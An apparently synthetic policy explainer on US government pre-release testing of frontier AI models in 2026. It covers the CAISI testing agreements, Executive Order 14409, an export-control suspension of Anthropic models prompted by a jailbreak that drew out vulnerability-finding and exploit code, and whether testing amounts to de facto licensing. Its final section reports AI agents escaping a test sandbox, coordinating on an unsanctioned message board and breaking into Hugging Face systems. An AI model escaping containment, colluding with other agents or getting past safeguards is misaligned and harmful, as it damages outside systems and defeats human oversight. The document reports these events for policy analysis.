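# When government testing of AI models before release becomes a license in practice

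## Government testing of AI models before release, and how a test differs from a license

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to the public. Developers test their own models. Since 2024, a small office in the US Commerce Department has also tested some of them under voluntary agreements with companies that build frontier models. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced ones of their time. The office has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

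A test produces information about a model, while a license gives its holder permission to act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two released models offline, both from the AI company Anthropic. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. Lawyers and policy analysts have since debated whether companies can still treat the government's voluntary testing as voluntary.

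### What a government tester does

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For hacking, testers want to know how far a model can get in finding a software flaw and writing code that exploits it. For biological and chemical weapons, they want to know whether the model gives a would-be attacker help that is hard to get elsewhere.

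NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from May 2026, gives the fullest public account of the testers' access. It says that developers frequently provide versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model that refuses to discuss a nerve agent may lack useful information about it, or may have been trained to withhold it. Removing the refusals lets testers measure the underlying ability, which matters because users often find ways around safeguards after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can ask questions that are themselves secret. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased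 models.

The developer gets advice in return. In 2024, when the first agreements were announced, the center planned to work with its British counterpart to give companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The 2026 announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims. NIST did not mention a pass mark, or a power to stop or delay a launch, in either announcement. Going by these announcements, a worrying result leads to a conversation, and the company decides what to do next.

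The public learns much less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. The center published some reports of its own but had stopped by August 2026, when Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

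The center can do some of its work without a company's cooperation. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose files anyone can download, after its release in June 2026. Agreements matter for unreleased models, which are stored on their developers' own computers. The government sees only what those developers choose to show, unless some law or pressure compels them to show more.

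### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The arrangement began in 2023, when President Biden's White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see today's policy as continuing that precedent. An executive order of October 2023 led to the founding of the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

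President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In a statement reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged the center's primary role to be more or less the same, and the center went on testing models.

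The expansion came on May 5, 2026, when NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs." NIST did not explain which terms had changed, so it is hard to judge from the announcements whether the companies took on any new obligation in 2026 or only agreed to new wording for an existing one.

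The office behind these agreements is small and has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November the office still had no permanent head, and NIST's chief was filling in. The office's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on the equivalent body.

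The center's latest name, CAISSI, follows from Trump's September 29, 2026 order that the executive branch replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page describes the order. By October 12, the new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move described in that report bears on the center's independence.

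### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The American system has two parts, the center's agreements and Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Most of the order is about defending government networks, but Section 3 is about new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to build two things.

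Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides whether each model qualifies and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Only hacking ability counts, so a model with alarming knowledge of pathogens but modest skill with software would fall outside the definition, although CAISSI might well test it. The order does not mention CAISSI. NIST's director has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, but is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult on designations.

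Because of this secrecy, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients, and outsiders get no chance to comment on the criteria as they usually would on a draft federal standard.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design together with developers. It has three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
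- They can give the government access to a covered frontier model for "up to 30 days" ahead of the date on which they intend to pass it on to "other trusted partners." Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections apply.
- They can work with the government to choose those trusted partners, the organizations that will use the model before the public can.

The last step is meant for defense. If a model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, the operators of power grids and banks would like to find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

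The 30-day review in clause (b) comes before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its release to the public. Many summaries of the order omit this distinction and call it a 30-day review before release. Suppose a developer follows every step and opens a covered model to the government on March 1, and the government uses all 30 days. The trusted partners receive the model on March 31. Section 3 does not limit how much later the public receives it. There is also no limit on how long the NSA director may take, before the 30 days begin, to decide whether the model is covered.

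Even the capped stage has no deadline for an answer. "Up to 30 days" describes how long the government may have access, but no official has to finish testing, report a result or raise an objection by the thirtieth day, and no clause treats silence as consent. Agencies that review drugs or exports work under a review clock, a rule that fixes when a reviewer's time starts, pauses and runs out, but Section 3 has no such rule. This may be harmless. The window runs back from the date on which developers "plan to release," so the company sets the schedule, and a reviewer whose approval nobody needs hardly needs a deadline. The gap becomes serious only if companies come to think that they must wait.

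Under clause (c), the disclaimer, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is a clear limit on section 3, but it does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, such as export controls, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers. Under section 5, the order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a developer who thought officials had exceeded the voluntary framework could not sue under clause (c) alone.

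The framework might answer some of these questions, but the White House has kept it secret. Officials announced on August 3 that it was finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that they did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with foreign governments. That last question matters to any developer that also gives its models to Britain's testers.

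### Licenses in law and in practice

A license is permission that the law requires before someone may sell, release or export something. An American drug company needs Food and Drug Administration approval to sell a new medicine, and selling without it is illegal even if the medicine turns out to be safe. Because the requirement comes from law, a company can usually look up who decides and on what grounds, and it can often challenge a refusal.

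A de facto license is a permission that no law requires but that firms cannot in practice do without. It is harder to recognize, since officials can truthfully deny that it exists. Ropes & Gray expected that the order's voluntary framework could harden over time, as companies that stayed out came under informal pressure while their peers took part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a liberal think tank, locates the functional equivalent of a license in control over three things: the standards that models must meet, who gets early access, and when companies may release. Control of that sort is the core of the idea, but it leaves out why companies submit to it and how far the practice spreads. A workable test has four parts:

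1. Firms expect a penalty if they go ahead without clearance.
2. An official's consent decides the launch date.
3. No public standard exists from which a firm could tell what passes.
4. Rival firms change their own plans in response.

A voluntary test works as a license only if companies expect so much harm from skipping it that launching without clearance stops being a serious option, for instance because the government could take the product off the market. Levi and colleagues find no sanction in the order for companies that stay out, but they expect that such companies might lose ground when competing for government contracts or trusted-partner status. Losing these benefits differs from a penalty because a company can forgo them and still launch its product.

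Government influence over a model's release is easy to confuse with a requirement for government consent. A developer that delays a launch for two weeks to fix a flaw that testers found is following good advice. If the developer has fixed the flaw, or the testers found none, and it still waits for an official to call with approval, the official is deciding the release date.

The absence of a public standard is the most debatable criterion for deciding whether testing is a license in practice, because a company may be unable to avoid seeking permission even when the standard is published in full. The criterion is included because, with a published standard and no legal duty to seek approval, a company could check its own model, launch it, and defend that decision in public or in court. Without a published standard, the company can learn whether its model passes only by asking the official,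 whose answer is in effect the standard.

If the government pressures one developer and its rivals carry on as before, the matter is a dispute with that company. It becomes a licensing system in practice when companies that no official has threatened start clearing their launches with the government.

Each of the four has an ordinary explanation when it occurs alone. Companies fear lawsuits if they skip a customary safety check, suppliers let large customers dictate delivery dates, informal advice rarely comes with published criteria, and competitors often copy one another. Calling something a de facto license therefore requires finding all four together. Two of them, the expected penalty and the reason for a rival's change of plan, depend on what executives privately believe, and dates and public statements are only indirect evidence of those beliefs. Stronger evidence would come from a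 company that launched over an official's objection, because the outcome would show whether it was penalized for doing so.

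## How AI models were held and cleared in the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted access to new models from two companies. It ordered Anthropic to keep two released models away from foreign nationals and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Both companies complied, and each had its model on general release within three weeks, after officials approved.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

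Officials became more interested in release dates after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, an arrangement much like the later executive order's use of trusted partners. By May 5, the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

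The White House nearly issued a stricter order than the one Trump signed. An earlier draft reportedly asked developers to share covered models with the government for up to 90 days, while the order of June 2 asked for up to 30. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House pulled the earlier draft on May 21, after Trump reportedly worried that it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese models.

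Around the same time, officials first threatened Anthropic with export controls. The White House said Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organization directly linked to China's ruling party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. Whichever version is right, officials were considering export controls before anyone reported a problem with the next model.

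That model came out on June 9 in two versions, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive security work. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

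Anthropic says it received explicit approval from the government to deploy Fable. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and neither cites a written clearance. The difference matters because the executive order does not define what an official's silence means.

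### The letter of June 12

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get past the models' safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon would not discuss the calls and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon researchers wrote the report that led to the government's action.

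Officials tried for hours on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

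Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic would need a license to export either model to any destination, or to make it available to a foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

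An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it applied. Anthropic's customers send requests to the model over the internet and do not receive a copy of it, and the export regulations do not control that kind of remote access.

Lutnick's restriction did not formally apply to American users, but Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Export controls also reach foreign nationals inside the United States, so the restriction covered foreign customers living there and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

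Officials seem to have wanted the models taken offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called Lutnick back that night and said the letter effectively meant taking them offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that the government was using export controls to block Fable for Americans and foreigners alike. Axios' account of the call supports that reading, but it relies on unnamed sources.

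### What the bypass showed

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complained on the evening of June 12 that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments." When Anthropic later ran a more detailed comparison, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested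 could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. According to Reuters, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* put the number above 100 and quoted the signers' complaint that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders."

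Administration officials portrayed Anthropic as careless. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first denied that the problem was real, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Officials also said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. That claim is hard to assess because Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch, and agencies did not finish the voluntary framework until August.

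Anthropic and the officials were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic focused on what the jailbreak had exposed, which its tests suggest was very little. Officials were worried about the capabilities that the safeguards still blocked. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If only Fable's safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking skill from the public, even a small flaw in them was a reason for concern.

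Anthropic replied that the Amazon bypass fell within a safety margin built into Fable's safeguards. Fable relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got past them would usually still be well short of the dangerous abilities. The company added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock the whole range of blocked hacking skills. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. A US official said the government had run its own tests but did not give the results.

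Officials also gave different reasons for the hold, and each implied a different way to end it. If the problem was a faulty safeguard, Anthropic had to repair it. If the danger was use by foreign military intelligence, Anthropic needed better control over who used its models. One official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos had to go through the administration so that it could make sure the government's own defenses were strong enough. Anthropic could not do that work. The company therefore could not tell from the officials' statements what would end the hold.

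### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its senior technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. The NSA, the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and the White House science office also joined the technical talks. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. The company made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them.

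Mythos 5 was the first to return. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials could see exactly who would be using it. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, lifted the license requirement for organizations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions regained access, and the letter did not mention Fable, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The State of AI reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to reimpose licensing.

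Lutnick fully withdrew the June 12 directive on June 30 in another letter, described in Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

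That verdict seems to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first fixes. Both may be true, since strong safeguards can still have one weakness that testers want fixed. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only through the company it tested and an unnamed official.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But in the same June 26 letter that contained the partial clearance, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." The passages that reporters quoted don't make clear whether he made that commitment a condition of the clearance.

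### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was nearly ready when Anthropic's model went offline. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The consultation therefore began before Lutnick's letter. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe restrictions.

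In the week of the launch, Altman told employees that the federal government had asked for a limited preview, The Information reported. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The model went to about 20 companies on June 26. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman said it was launching in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on."

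OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says that the company limited the preview "at their request," meaning the government's, and describes the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." Literally, this means only that OpenAI told officials who the customers were. Axios reported that the government had approved them, which fits Altman's reported remark to his staff. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* also describes them as White House-approved. The evidence favors approval, although OpenAI's announcement does not use that word.

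OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default," because the restriction kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons for a phased release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, stayed below the "Critical" hacking threshold in the company's internal safety policy, but OpenAI said it was being cautious because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. An official had said two weeks earlier that anything at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws.

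On July 3 the wider launch was still on hold, and OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with the government. On July 8 Axios reported that the White House had cleared the launch. The clearance followed technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the launch Altman had planned to open to everyone.

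### The framework, the task force and later launches

The voluntary framework was meant to replace such improvised talks. A White House official said agencies had completed it by the August 1 deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The first big launches after that came in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two days later OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, which it had submitted for government review under the framework, according to Fortune (2026).

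Astra's release looked much like that of GPT-5.6. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days." This time, though, the documented reason for the delay was OpenAI's own decision. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that the company slowed the release to add safety testing after it concluded that Astra's hacking skills could reach its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI had also added safeguards after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A staged release is therefore weak evidence of government control unless there is also a record of who asked for the stages.

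On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

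The Super Intelligence Force's first meeting produced no new rules for releases. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Officials had made a similar complaint to Anthropic in June, when they faulted its attitude to the Amazon report as much as the flaw itself.

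OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 together with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both reached the company's workplace product, coding tool and developer interface that day, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The June and September launches, by contrast, were staged. The same-day release does not show whether officials reviewed the models, since a review could have ended before launch day.

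### Applying the four-part test

If the Commerce Department had the authority it claimed, Anthropic faced an ordinary license requirement for 18 days. No law required permission for GPT-5.6 or the launches after it, so they are better cases for judging whether testing had become a license in practice. The June 12 letter is relevant mainly as evidence of what other companies had reason to fear.

The absence of a public standard is the best documented of the four parts. The government's hacking benchmarks are classified, and OpenAI submitted Astra for review under an unpublished framework. The official's phrase about models at the level of Mythos was the closest thing to a public threshold, and a company could not have confidently tested a model against it.

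There is good evidence that government consent decided when GPT-5.6 launched. OpenAI documented the government's request, and Altman said the company had planned an open launch for that day. The July 8 clearance is known from news reports, but the broad release followed within a day. For Astra, only the submission is on record. Its release date may have depended on the government's answer or on OpenAI's own testing.

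Whether companies expected a penalty must be partly inferred. Both sides' sources agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models on June 12 before Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic turned down the informal request and within hours received a legal order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI knew this when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. One person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not cross the White House. But OpenAI never said that it feared an order. It said that it wanted a faster route to a broad release, which a company would also say if it simply wanted good relations with its reviewers.

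Anthropic's claim that it had approval for Fable complicates the comparison with a license. If the claim is true, the company was punished despite having clearance, which protected it for three days. Officials say Anthropic ignored the spirit of the order, and their account fits a penalty for skipping a required step much better.

The remaining part of the test is whether rivals changed their plans. OpenAI did, but at the government's direct request and after a month of consultation, so Anthropic's experience alone cannot explain the change. In September, OpenAI submitted Astra for clearance with no reported threat against the company, which is closer to what the test requires, but OpenAI is only one rival. All four parts of the test were plausibly met for GPT-5.6 between June 26 and July 9, though OpenAI's fear of a penalty is inferred from the timing. For the launches since then, the record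 establishes a secret standard and at least one voluntary submission, which is too little to show that a company could not have gone ahead without consent.

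## The case for early government access without a license

The White House denies that it approves AI models. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" for GPT-5.6 and quoted a White House official who objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies."

The administration, developers that have agreed to testing, and some former national security officials support early government access without a license. They argue that people who protect computer networks need the most capable models before attackers have them, and that only the government can judge some of the dangers. They also argue that a voluntary scheme can start sooner and adapt faster than a law, and that it leaves the release decision with the company.

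### A head start for defenders

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, but fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker can act as soon as he has working code, while a defender has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and get it installed on every affected machine. Rushing that work can do harm. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. The paper argues that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than the writing of patches, so flaws may accumulate faster than anyone can fix them.

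If trusted defenders get a model first, they can start patching before attackers have anything similar. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this head start to an "adaptation buffer," the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its spread. The buffer is short, since they estimated in June that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by about eight months. They also concede that early access for defenders makes everyone else wait longer for a useful product and leaves outsiders unable to check a developer's claims about the model.

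Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made the same case in September, saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure," according to CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security* (2026). Axios reported that General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, expects poorly funded sectors to suffer most and to need federal help.

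Supporters disagree about how long the head start should be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) opposes a strict licensing regime but doubts that the order's 30 days will leave agencies ready. The think tank wants a permanent channel that would give vetted teams at agencies such as the NSA each new model before or soon after its release. Some industry officials had pushed for only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

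A longer window might not help much. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of essays from the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren points out that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. School districts and water plants struggle to install patches consistently, and the federal government has cut the cybersecurity staff who might have helped them. This weakens the case for early access, but it does not strengthen the case for a license, because the same patches would go uninstalled under a mandatory review.

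### What the government knows

Microsoft, which agreed to testing in May, says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the American and British testing bodies and the agencies they work with. For example, a developer can establish that its model breaks into a certain kind of router, but it may have no way to know that a military network relies on that router or that a foreign intelligence service is already attacking it.

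In his half of the Council on Foreign Relations piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, writes that the government "cannot assess what it cannot see," because only the companies that build frontier models can observe how those models behave. He says the companies lack the experience to judge which threats are serious. He thinks early access can correct both problems if each side treats it as real collaboration, and he considers that collaboration more important than the legal text.

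The argument is strongest for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. It is weaker for hacking, where private companies employ many of the leading experts. Yet the executive order uses only hacking ability to determine which models it covers.

The NSA also wants the models for its own work. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether he meant testing models or using them. The NSA was already trying out Mythos on American military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A developer might gladly help patch hospital software but hesitate to supply an espionage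 tool, and the defensive case for early access does not settle whether it should do both.

### Flexibility and the final decision

Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it got through the process. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information instead. The 48 hours are an exaggeration, but rules for AI models can go out of date quickly. Nguyen notes that a model which looks unremarkable in isolated tests can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. Officials will miss such cases if they define covered models too narrowly, but too broad a definition will overload the few people able to do the testing.

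The order requires agencies to "develop and maintain" their hacking benchmarks. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes this to mean that the tests will change as models improve, and contrasts them with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. Officials can revise a secret test quickly, but it gives developers little to plan around.

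The record supports the claim that a voluntary scheme is faster to set up. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and agencies had finished their framework by August. Congress had not passed a testing requirement by July. A 2025 bill to require evaluation of certain models before deployment was then on the Congressional Research Service's list of proposed legislation. The claim about obsolescence is weaker, because Congress could require testing and let an agency update the thresholds.

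Supporters also value that the scheme lets companies choose whether to take part. Kit Conklin, a contributor to deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), calls voluntary evaluation "a far better approach" than broad licensing because it lets the United States reduce the risks without losing ground to China. Earlier in 2026, the administration had briefly considered a stricter process like the one for new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, walked back that idea within a day, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*. She said the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers."

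David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that a 30-day window would let developers take part "without delaying new model releases," as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. GPT-5.6 complicates his claim, because its broad launch came late despite a month of previews for officials. But the framework did not exist yet, which was partly why OpenAI accepted an improvised restriction. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases," so it hoped that accepting the restriction once would lead to more predictable treatment later.

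By October the administration was relying even more on industry. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed to stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen predicts that the companies will form a self-regulatory organization, much as American brokerage firms have. He thinks self-regulation can work, but not if the six companies define safety and judge their own compliance. He wants a national laboratory or a similar research center to help decide what the companies measure.

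### The break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the internal production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

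These incidents support one premise of the case for early access, that a model can harm outsiders without any customer using it. A government that examines a model only after its public launch may therefore be too late. CIO Dive (2026) reported that oversight became more urgent in Washington partly because of the Hugging Face breach.

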